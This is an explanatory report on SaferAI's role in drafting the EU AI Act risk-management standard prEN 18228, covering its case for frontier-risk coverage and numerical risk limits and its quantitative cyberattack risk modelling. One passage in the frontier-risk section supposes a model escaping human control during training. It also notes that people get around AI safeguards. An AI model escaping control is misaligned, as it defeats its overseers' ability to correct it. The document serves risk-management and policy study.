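# SaferAI and the European standard on AI risk management

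## How European AI standards are written, and SaferAI's part in it

SaferAI is a French non-profit, started in 2023, that works on managing risks from AI. Its staff help write prEN 18228, "AI Risk Management", a draft European standard meant to show companies how to comply with Article 9 of the EU's 2024 AI Act. JTC 21, a joint committee of two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the standard. SaferAI wants it to include numerical limits on risk and to cover frontier risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, for example through help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Whether SaferAI can achieve these aims depends on how the AI Act divides its duties and how European standards are made.

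### Article 9 and the job of a standard

Article 9 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those used for purposes the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring or critical infrastructure. A provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also take account of what it learns once the system is on the market, adopt measures to address the risks, and test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it set beforehand. The provider must judge the remaining risk, called the residual risk, acceptable both for each hazard and overall.

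The Act sets no level at which risk becomes acceptable. In their guide to standard-setting under the Act, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) list what a standard could add: to whom the risk must be acceptable, who should decide, when to consult the people affected, how to estimate residual risk, and which hazards a competent provider should know about. Food safety experts can set a maximum lead content in parts per million because they have long experience with the products. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg think similar limits are unlikely for high-risk AI because the products are too varied and too new.

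EU legislators have left technical detail to standards since 1985. A law sets out "essential requirements", and the European Commission then asks a standards body to work out how to meet them. Regulation 1025/2012, as consolidated by the European Union (2024), defines a "harmonised standard" as a European standard adopted in response to such a request. Following one is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities and courts presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. In its public answers on AI standards, the European Commission says this shifts the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts the product must show that it does not conform. A company that doesn't follow the standard can still comply with the law, but it has to rely on its own reading of the requirements.

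The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Each harmonised standard has an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to articles of the law and lists the requirements it does not cover. Providers must still meet those requirements, but without the presumption. If the standard covers a requirement with a weak clause, a company that satisfies the clause still gets the presumption, so the wording is worth arguing over.

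### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The dispute about SaferAI's proposals depends on the AI Act's distinction between high-risk systems, which Articles 8 to 15 govern, and general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which Articles 53 and 55 govern. Under Article 53, the maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Their makers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A voluntary Code of Practice explains these duties in more detail.

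JTC 21 is working on the high-risk side of this division. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a first standardisation request in May 2023, before the Act was final. Two years later it replaced that request with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The new request has ten subjects, with risk management listed first. It covers Articles 9 to 15, Article 17 on quality management and Article 43 on conformity assessment. It does not cover Articles 53 and 55, though the Commission could request standards for them later.

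The two sides overlap when, for example, a company builds a hiring tool on somebody else's language model. The tool is a high-risk system, so its provider must satisfy Article 9, while the model's maker is responsible for the model under Article 53 and perhaps Article 55. How far the tool's provider must deal with dangers that come from the model is open to argument, and SaferAI's case for covering frontier risk bears on that question.

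In its request, the Commission also told the standards bodies to cover every element of Article 9 and to understand risk as the Act does, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It asked for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. Supporters of numerical limits can cite all of these instructions. But the Commission also defined the "state of the art", which the standards must reflect, as accepted good practice that need not include research still at an experimental stage. Anyone who thinks methods for quantifying AI risk are immature can cite that definition.

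### From working draft to Official Journal

Drafting begins in a working group. National standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France and DIN in Germany, nominate most of its experts, and neither CEN nor CENELEC pays them. The experts pool contributions, write a text and work through comments until they reach consensus, which can take a long time. At the end of 2025, the risk management group was still reviewing more than 400 "reconsideration requests" on its draft, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The group's chair, Renaud di Francesco, had died suddenly at the end of 2024, as the February issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported.

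The committee then holds a ballot on whether the draft is ready to go further. In late 2025, JTC 21 was launching two such ballots, on drafts about the trustworthiness of AI systems.

The Commission then reviews the text. Its officials told JTC 21 in November 2025 that they would assess every requested standard before enquiry, and for AI they do this themselves instead of hiring consultants. The Commission described their checklist in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. An earlier review of all the drafts, in February 2025, had found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

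At enquiry, the draft goes to the national bodies, which comment and vote. Members of the public can also comment through their country's body without joining it. Countries often want opposite changes. The working group can look for a compromise or reject a comment, but the country that made a rejected comment may later vote "no". A very hostile response can force a rewrite and a second enquiry. According to Pouget and colleagues, the group may also drop material that has proved too controversial, even if the standard then no longer covers everything the Commission requested. This could happen to any contested proposal, including one from SaferAI.

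Under the ordinary rules, the national bodies then hold a formal vote to accept or reject the revised text, and may suggest only minor edits. If they accept it, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. It brings a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed the finished text and cited it in the Official Journal, and member states or the European Parliament can still object after that. If a standard fails the assessment, the Commission may write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act.

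The whole programme is late. The first request set a deadline of 30 April 2025, the second moved it to 31 August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in May 2026. A Luxembourg government sheet on Portail Qualité lists it as still under development, alongside EN 18286, a sister standard on quality management that CEN and CENELEC have already published.

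Only the national bodies vote. The Commission had seven officials registered with JTC 21 in February 2026; they attend meetings and explain the law but do not draft. Four organisations that the EU funds to represent wider interests also take part without a vote: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards for small firms. They can still influence the drafting. Small Business Standards, for instance, supplies the convenor, or chair, of the working group that hosts the risk management standard.

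### SaferAI and its people

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI after co-founding EffiSciences, which runs training in responsible AI. *Siméon CAMPOS*, an April 2025 speaker biography from SCAI, describes him as SaferAI's executive director and as a technical expert at CEN-CENELEC and at ISO/IEC, the corresponding international bodies. The OECD's undated profile, *Siméon Campos*, lists the same expert roles but describes him at SaferAI only as founder and board member.

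James Gealy leads SaferAI's standards work and holds the more important position on prEN 18228. AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy* lists him as co-project leader of the European risk management standard, while Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* describes him as co-editing it. He also edits an ISO/IEC document on benchmarking and red-teaming language models (deliberately searching for ways to make them misbehave). Before working on AI standards, he spent fifteen years in the American and European space industries, where, according to his OECD profile, *James Gealy*, he trained satellite operators and worked on the testing and launch of spacecraft that resupply the International Space Station.

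These biographies don't give the date either man joined the committee or name a national body. Campos was an expert there by April 2025. The national body may be AFNOR, since they work for a French organisation, but this is a guess.

A project leader or editor turns contributions into clauses, keeps the document coherent and proposes answers to comments. This role carries influence, because the other experts debate wording that the leader or editor has already drafted, but it carries no power to decide. The experts must reach consensus before a draft moves on, the national bodies can vote it down, and the Commission can decline to cite it. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct also obliges experts to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even against their employers' preferences. Gealy also shares the leadership. His title is therefore not evidence that he or SaferAI wrote any particular clause.

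SaferAI's position on the committee differs from that of many other non-profits. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the JTC 21 plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025. Some non-profits, such as the 5Rights Foundation and Equinet, came as civil society organisations, while SaferAI's representatives attended as part of their national delegations. ETUC mentions these delegations in the plural, so the representatives may have come from more than one country. A place in a delegation gives SaferAI a route to a vote that ETUC and ANEC lack, but the delegation has to present the position agreed by its national committee, where SaferAI is one member among many.

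Besides its work on the standard, SaferAI rates AI companies on their risk management, studies how to quantify risk from models that can help with cyberattacks, and took part in work on the Code of Practice. On the funding platform Manifund, the grantmaker Adam Gleave praised it as a well-informed source on standards, but warned that rapid growth under inexperienced leaders would strain its management. SaferAI said there that its money comes from several institutional and private funders in the wider AI safety field, but that it could not publish the full list.

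### Who sits on the committee, and what outsiders can see

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct one in January 2025 from LinkedIn profiles and other public information. Its paper *Bias baked in* identified 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%. Academia and think tanks accounted for 16% and civil society for 9%. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each. One expert recalled hearing much the same opinion from people from seven countries, then discovering that they all had the same line manager.

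The count relies on what people choose to put online, and it is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. It accepts that industry was in the majority and calls this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later the Commission told the Ombudsman that, in a survey JTC 21 began in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey and the campaigners' tally may differ partly because they use different categories. A self-employed consultant, for example, could count as an "independent" in the survey and as a consultant in the tally. Outsiders cannot check this because the survey results are on a platform that only members can open.

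Neither figure measures votes, for which the national committees matter more. The few committees that publish their membership appear to have a larger share of industry members than the survey suggests. Corporate Europe Observatory counted more than half of AFNOR's AI committee as industry and 4% as civil society. At BSI, the British body, two of 89 members came from civil society.

The rules also keep the discussions confidential. Working documents must stay within the participating bodies, and participants may not reveal who else attended or whom those people work for. Outsiders can read what SaferAI publishes under its own name and the draft released at enquiry. They cannot see what SaferAI proposed in the discussions or how the other experts responded, unless someone with the right to disclose it does so.

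In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained about these rules to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. It wanted the European Commission to have experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and meeting minutes made public. EU judges have held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. The Commission answered that this applies only to standards it has already cited, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected holding the committee to the conflict-of-interest rules that bind its own expert groups, saying they would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs.

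The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. Her letter of April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, pointed out that the judges had left open whether the public interest might also extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The case record of the European Ombudsman (2026) dates her decision to 25 November 2026 and lists a finding of no maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to improve the transparency of the bodies that write the standards. The Commission is not legally obliged to comply.

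## SaferAI's case for covering frontier risk and setting numerical limits

SaferAI's staff have published several papers and posts on managing AI risk, but those discussed here do not describe what the staff have proposed inside JTC 21. A May 2026 interview with James Gealy comes closest, since it covered the role of standards in the AI Act, but Z/Yen's summary of it mentions no proposed clause. SaferAI also wrote most of this work for companies that develop the most capable models, whereas Article 9 governs providers of high-risk systems such as hiring tools. How the work would apply to prEN 18228 is therefore partly inference.

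*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of SaferAI's approach. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety policies of five AI companies with international standards. Only three of the memo's 23 authors, including Gealy and Campos, work at SaferAI, so its conclusions are not SaferAI's alone.

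### Covering frontier risk

In their memo, Ziosi and colleagues argue that existing standards on AI risk fit frontier models badly because experts designed them for systems with a particular application, before general-purpose models became common. ISO reviews its standards only every five years. The main general standard on risk management, ISO 31000, and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894, do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents. Such standards also rarely mention outside testing of models, or safeguards that frontier developers use, such as filtering against misuse and releasing a model in stages. However, they make their recommendations for future standards on frontier AI and do not ask JTC 21 to widen its draft.

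Campos and colleagues argue that an AI model, unlike an aircraft, could cause harm while its developer is still building it, for instance by escaping human control during training. They therefore want most of the risk management done before the final training run, when there is time to prepare safeguards and less commercial pressure to release the model. Much of this work falls to the developer, who can test the model during training, protect it from theft and train it to refuse dangerous requests. A standard that covered only the finished hiring tool would leave out this work.

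A more direct argument for covering frontier risk under Article 9, which SaferAI does not make in these texts, is based on the supply chain. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model usually knows much less about the model than its maker does. The company can test the model's answers, but it may not know what the training data contained, what dangerous abilities the maker's tests found, or how often people get around the safeguards. Yet Article 9 requires the company to identify the foreseeable risks of its system, some of which come from the model. A standard could specify what the company must obtain from the maker and what to do if the maker refuses.

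This argument supports sharing information more strongly than it supports covering frontier risk as a whole. The provider of a hiring tool needs to know whether the model treats applicants unfairly, but the applicants' safety depends little on whether the same model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The two concerns overlap more when the system itself could do large-scale harm, for example if it controlled part of a power grid.

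The AI Act also already gives model makers their own duties. Sebastian Hallensleben (2025), in slides for an event at JTC 21's Copenhagen plenary, placed the committee's standards late in the supply chain and the Code of Practice early in it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) likewise treated general-purpose AI as a separate challenge for standards under the Act. Outside JTC 21, Gealy leads a preliminary ISO/IEC project on the safety of "AI models, systems and applications", according to Z/Yen.

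### From a list of dangers to a limit

The framework begins with identifying risks. A developer goes through published lists of known risks and may leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Testers inside and outside the company then look for unlisted dangers. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. Such a model might help with biological weapons by using papers the user supplies, even if it learned little about the subject in training.

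The developer next models how each danger could lead to harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes this as combining tracing the path from a source of danger to the harm with estimating how likely and severe the harm is. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which start from an initial fault and follow its possible consequences, and fault trees, which start from a failure and work back to its causes. For AI, one step on the path might be a criminal group using a language model to find a weakness in a company's software.

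The third step is to set a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues define it as the total risk from AI systems that society is willing to accept. They prefer to express it as a probability and severity over a period, such as a maximum chance per year of a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to measure, they would describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability. One of their examples is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

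They describe the fully numerical version both as probability multiplied by severity and as a cap on the chance of a stated loss, and these can give different results. A 1% chance of losing $500 million and a 0.01% chance of losing $50 billion both come to an expected loss of $5 million, but a rule that capped the chance of losing $500 million or more at 0.1% would allow only the second. A standard that required a number would have to specify which kind.

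The developer then turns the tolerance into things it can measure. A "key risk indicator" is a sign of danger, such as the model's score on a test of hacking skill. A "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work, such as how often testers get past them. Each risk indicator is paired with a control indicator, so that once the model reaches a certain score, the safeguards must reach a certain strength. Campos and colleagues give an example, which they label fictional, of a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The model then needs a specified level of protection against theft to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%. If the developer can't meet the required level, it must pause development until it can.

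A company's capability threshold is therefore different from its risk tolerance. The company has to act when a model reaches the threshold, and its safeguards must then be strong enough to keep risk within the tolerance. The minimum strength depends on both the tolerance and the model's level of capability.

Finally, the company assigns each risk an owner, a senior manager who must keep it under control. A chief risk officer runs the process and challenges managers' decisions but owns none of the risks, to avoid a conflict of interest. The board oversees the managers, internal and external auditors check whether the process works, and the company tells the public about the risks and how it governs them.

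### An invented example

The figures here are invented. Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of major attack 20 times a year, and each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. A new AI model triples the chance of success to 0.15%, which raises the expected number to 0.03 a year, an increase of 0.02. If the tolerance for added risk is 0.005 a year, safeguards must remove 0.015 of that 0.02, or 75%.

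The developer's engineers can use that percentage as a target. If a safeguard either denies an attacker all help from the model or fails completely, it has to work in 15 of the 20 attempts. Those 15 attempts contribute 0.0075 expected successes a year, and the other five, made with the model's help, contribute another 0.0075. The total is 0.015, the original 0.01 plus the permitted 0.005.

If the developer has promised only to keep the added risk "low", it could say that 0.02 is low, since that means one extra attack in 50 years, and release the model with no safeguards. A critic could say that even 0.005 is too high for an attack that shuts down hospitals. The word "low" also doesn't specify whether to count the added risk or the total, or whether the limit applies to each model or to all the developer's models together. If the next model triples the chance of success again, the developer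 can call that increase low as well.

The calculation depends heavily on its inputs. If the chance of success without AI is 0.005%, the model adds 0.002 a year, and the developer needs no safeguards. If the chance is 0.5%, the model adds 0.2 a year, and safeguards must remove 97.5% of that increase.

### Setting numerical limits

SaferAI's main argument for numerical limits is that a developer can reinterpret a vague limit it set for itself. The post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* uses the example of OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which depended on whether a model could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". People can disagree about how much help is meaningful, and the company can change its interpretation when the limit becomes inconvenient. The threshold also describes the model's capabilities rather than the likely harm, so it can't show whether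 the safeguards are sufficient. An earlier post, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, criticised the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for having no defined risk tolerance.

Ziosi and colleagues found much the same in the 2025 policies of those three companies and of Microsoft and Meta. The companies mostly described their thresholds in words and seldom explained why they had chosen them. It was also unclear whether similar levels for different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, represented similar amounts of risk. In their memo, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards tie thresholds explicitly to severity and likelihood. They ask for less than Campos and colleagues do, because they don't insist on numbers and want developers only to explain why they chose a qualitative or quantitative approach.

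SaferAI cites precedents from aviation and nuclear power. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures, those that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely, to fewer than one per billion flight hours. For a single aircraft in constant flight, that is one failure in about 114,000 years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of less than a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year.

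Before it used such figures, the nuclear industry argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that severe accidents were sufficiently unlikely, which required estimates of probability. The commission published the first systematic set of estimates, known as WASH-1400, in 1975. Critics attacked the study, and in 1979 the commission partly rejected its findings. But the study had identified seemingly minor events as major contributors to risk, and the Three Mile Island accident that year developed through such events. SaferAI concludes that even poor estimates are worth publishing, because they expose the assumptions behind them and let other experts correct particular mistakes.

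This history is a stronger argument for starting to estimate AI risk now than for putting a limit in a standard now. The commission's safety goals, which Campos and colleagues cite as a model, date from 1983, eight years after WASH-1400. In both industries, a public regulator set the limit. Campos and colleagues want regulators to do this for AI too, through a democratic process. Until that happens, they say, developers should set and document their own limits, consult the public and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

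JTC 21 is not a regulator, so the framework gives little support for it to choose a number itself. The framework gives more support for requiring every provider to state and defend a number. According to CEN-CENELEC's summary, the draft prEN 18228 falls between these options. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the acceptable level. Opponents of numerical limits argue that the methods are too immature and the products too varied.

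### Trying to produce the numbers

Campos and colleagues accepted in February 2025 that existing methods could not rigorously show that safeguards kept risk within a tolerance. SaferAI has since tried to improve the methods. A first study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used experts to connect a model's test scores with real-world risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) then set out a general approach. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state hackers. For each, they estimated:

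expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

They first estimated the risk when attackers use little or no AI, drawing on threat reports and past cases. To estimate the chance of success, they split each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving from one computer to another. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they multiplied each step's chance of success, assuming the previous step had worked.

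To estimate how AI changes these figures, Murray and colleagues then used two sets of tests, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of real software weaknesses that researchers had reported for a reward. They asked cybersecurity experts what an attacker could achieve with a model able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values, then revised their answers after a discussion. One attack scenario, ransomware against small firms, needed 50 sets of estimates from each expert. According to SaferAI's post, that scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

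For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. A computer then combined many random values from the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible damage for each scenario.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for phishing. For a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two sets, the estimates were significantly higher still. In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the October 2025 AI seemed to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. In the simulated experts' estimates, AI tools sometimes misled or slowed down skilled attackers. The ranges in these estimates were also narrower than those without AI and left out some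 of the very high values, which lowered the average, so part of the apparent fall comes from the method.

In the one scenario that humans also estimated, the simulated experts' figures for the chance of success were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. In the invented example above, a tenfold change in one input moved the required safeguards from none to 75%. The humans also disagreed among themselves, especially about the quantities. One put a value at a third of its baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

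Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as judging which defences to strengthen first. In the small-firm scenario, for example, attackers without AI had more trouble gaining higher access rights on a computer than moving through the network. With late-2025 AI, moving through the network became the harder step.

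SaferAI has not yet checked the risk models against records of real attacks. The models also hold defences constant as AI improves, and they handle rare but enormous losses poorly. The most important limitation for a standard is that Murray and colleagues assumed attackers had unrestricted access to the AI, because people can still get around the safeguards on leading AI systems. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets such access, but have not done so. Their models therefore estimate how much risk AI adds, but not the residual risk after safeguards, which a provider would have to compare with a limit.

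A commenter on SaferAI's post doubted that combining many small estimates was the best way to estimate total damage. He thought it would be more accurate to describe an AI model in detail to experts and ask them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. He argued that multiplying separate factors misses how they affect each other. If attacks became more profitable, for instance, more people would attempt them and victims would spend more on defence. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a detailed risk model shows where the risk comes from, but agreed that treating the factors as independent was a limitation. The commenter answered that experts who agree on every narrow question but not on the total must disagree with the risk model, so the method could hide uncertainty.

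Other researchers are attempting similar estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes setting limits with Bayesian networks, the same kind of probability model that Murray and colleagues used. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a pilot survey in which cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters considered what would happen if AI widely enabled moderately skilled attackers to develop elite hacking tools. In that case, their median estimate of the chance that some worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was about three times as high, and they expected total annual damage to be two to five times as high. Researchers can evidently produce such estimates, but a range as wide as two to five times could put the same model on either side of a limit.

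SaferAI says it has begun working with government AI safety institutes and the European Commission to help organisations build their own risk models. It is now applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For loss of human control over AI, it told the commenter that it was taking a very different and "more qualitative" approach. SaferAI has therefore not yet shown how to meet a standard that would require a numerical estimate for every frontier risk.

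## The case for a general product-safety standard without set risk levels

The draft prEN 18228 treats AI risk management as a kind of product safety, covers AI systems in general and lets each provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. Researchers, officials and industry groups have argued for standards roughly like this. They were writing about European or international AI standards in general, not answering SaferAI, and several would accept part of what SaferAI wants.

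### A standard for every kind of high-risk system

One argument rests on the European Commission's 2025 request, which told CEN and CENELEC to "primarily focus" on the specific hazards of high-risk systems and tied the risks in question to a system's intended purpose. High-risk systems include exam-marking software, credit scoring, medical devices and machinery. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) estimates that 10% to 20% of EU AI companies make such systems. Far fewer companies make frontier models. A standard built around those models would give the maker of exam-marking software little help and could leave parts of Article 9 uncovered.

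*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes what the standards should contain, though it isn't an official Commission position. It recommends mainly "horizontal" requirements, which apply across sectors, with extra ones for particular sectors or technologies where necessary. It also cautions that too many requirements would be counterproductive, especially if they are abstract.

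There is also a practical reason for this focus. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, explain that conventional risk management starts from a product's intended use and its foreseeable misuse. If a system gives medical advice on a few conditions, an assessor can test it for that use. A model such as GPT-4 has no single use, so the assessor has to guess what people will do with it and tends to fall back on generic dangers, such as hate speech or leaked personal data.

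However, the JRC brief also supports part of the case for covering frontier risk. It says the standards must work for high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model, and that the drafters should take full account of modern AI techniques. On this reading, the mandate excludes the model maker's own duties but includes dangers that the model brings into a high-risk system. Medical software offers a precedent. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the standard IEC 62304 makes device manufacturers assess any off-the-shelf software they build in. If the supplier's documentation is inadequate, the manufacturer must add its own controls, risk analysis and testing. JTC 21 could write a similar clause for language models without going beyond the request.

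Such a clause would not cover harm the same model causes through another product, and the argument from the mandate is strong for such harm.

The mandate is much weaker as an argument against numerical limits. On accuracy, the Commission asked for standards that make providers "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own metrics and levels. Where justified, it also wanted tools for measuring certain kinds of system against suitably defined levels. The JRC authors doubt that a standard can prescribe accuracy thresholds for every system, and think it should ensure that providers can show the thresholds they choose are appropriate. On risk management, they expect providers to test their safeguards against suitable "metrics and thresholds". None of this requires JTC 21 to set numerical limits itself, but it allows a standard that requires providers to set their own.

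### Fundamental rights and numerical limits

Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, say the EU had never before used product standards to certify that a product respects such rights. They think this use of standards can't work, because whether something violates a right depends on context and is for a court to decide. In their view, a limit on unfairness in a standard would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, which the law doesn't recognise. A company could also declare its product "fair enough" and stop trying to improve it.

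Even choosing what to measure is a value judgment. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A hiring tool that makes no mistakes shortlists 50 men and 30 women. By one definition the tool is fair, because it treats every qualified applicant alike. But the women's selection rate is only 60% of the men's, and under the American "four-fifths rule" a ratio below 80% may indicate discrimination. To reach 80%, the tool would have to shortlist 10 unqualified women or reject 13 qualified men. A committee that wrote either definition into a standard would be deciding a question that legislators and judges normally decide. The law also differs between countries. One standards expert told the Oxford researchers Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi that a system built to the four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK.

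Some of the people who write the standards appear to share this caution. Pouget and Zuhdi report that standard-setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority to interpret the law. The consumer group ANEC and the digital rights group EDRi also wanted such decisions kept within the democratic process. Neither group usually sides with industry, so the objection isn't just a way for companies to avoid strict rules.

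Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees that standards should exclude rights. She argues that many of the dangers of high-risk AI are dangers to rights, so a standard for reducing those dangers has to consider rights. Ho-Dac is a law professor and a volunteer expert on AFNOR's AI committee, but writes in a personal capacity. Gornet and Maxwell would accept much of her argument. They want standards to define the available measures of fairness and describe good procedures, so that companies disclose comparable results and a regulator or judge can decide what is acceptable.

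Regulators can also use a number to decide when to investigate. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission could require further investigation whenever a job-evaluation system shows a consistent 20% gap in scores between protected groups, with a much lower threshold for access to medical care. A 15% gap in job-evaluation scores wouldn't trigger an investigation, but that wouldn't make it lawful by default.

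The rights objection applies much less to deaths from a cyberattack. Life is a fundamental right too, but nobody needs a judge to establish that patients died when a hospital's computers failed. Experts can roughly estimate the probability of such an event without first resolving a dispute over what counts as a death. Gornet and Maxwell note that product-safety standards often set thresholds, such as a level of fire resistance or an error rate for a machine's safety component. They consider this nearly impossible for AI today because AI systems behave probabilistically and their test results depend heavily on the situation. Better measurement methods could remove that objection.

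Who should set the limit is a harder question, because a private committee that set a tolerable number of deaths would be making a political choice, even if it could count the deaths perfectly. SaferAI's own framework assigns that choice to regulators.

### Settled practice and unsettled measurement

Standards usually record methods that already work. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and concluded that traditional standards bodies should keep to well-established, or "trailing-edge", issues. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write, and faster procedures allow less scrutiny. Roberts and Ziosi would leave detailed technical specifications, such as methods for testing the newest models, to government AI safety institutes and industry groups such as MLCommons, which produces benchmarks. The traditional bodies would write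 the higher-level rules and work with these newer organisations on the details.

Ziosi also led the 2025 memo on safety frameworks that Gealy and Campos helped to write, so the two positions are evidently at least partly compatible. The interviews were about fairness in language models, not cyberattacks or biological weapons. The finding about speed probably applies to those dangers too, since methods of testing for them also change quickly. The interviewees' other main worry, that standards bodies are bad at settling moral questions, applies less well.

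Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* why measurement is difficult. The same model can give different answers to the same question. Benchmarks often reward superficial pattern-matching, and a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. Providers may also update a model after testing it. For new models, it is hard even to estimate how likely a hazard is. A limit is of little use in a conformity assessment if two competent laboratories can reach opposite conclusions about whether a product exceeds it.

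Bisconti and Galisai say that even with perfect measurements, a general standard couldn't set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector. A rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose a general standard that specifies the process, the families of tests and the evidence to keep, with "profiles" that add the thresholds for sectors such as health care or rail.

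They see ways to write standards before the science improves. A standard could define a test as reproducible if its results stay stable under controlled changes, even if the outputs aren't identical, and require laboratories to report the variation they find. Where nobody knows the right threshold, it could require a staged release, with monitoring to catch early signs of harm. A staged release seems sensible for a hiring tool, because its mistakes show up in the data and the provider can withdraw it. It offers less protection against a rare catastrophe, because a small trial would probably reveal nothing and the catastrophe itself might be the first clear sign of harm.

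The maturity objection is stronger against required test scores than against limits on the chance of harm. prEN 18228 reached enquiry three years after the Commission's first request, so a required score on a particular hacking test could easily be obsolete by the time of the vote. A limit on the yearly chance of a stated harm, like the nuclear safety goals SaferAI cites, isn't tied to a particular test, so it need not change when the tests do. But somebody has to show that a product meets the limit, and the estimates in SaferAI's own cyberattack study differ widely, which supports SaferAI's critics on this point.

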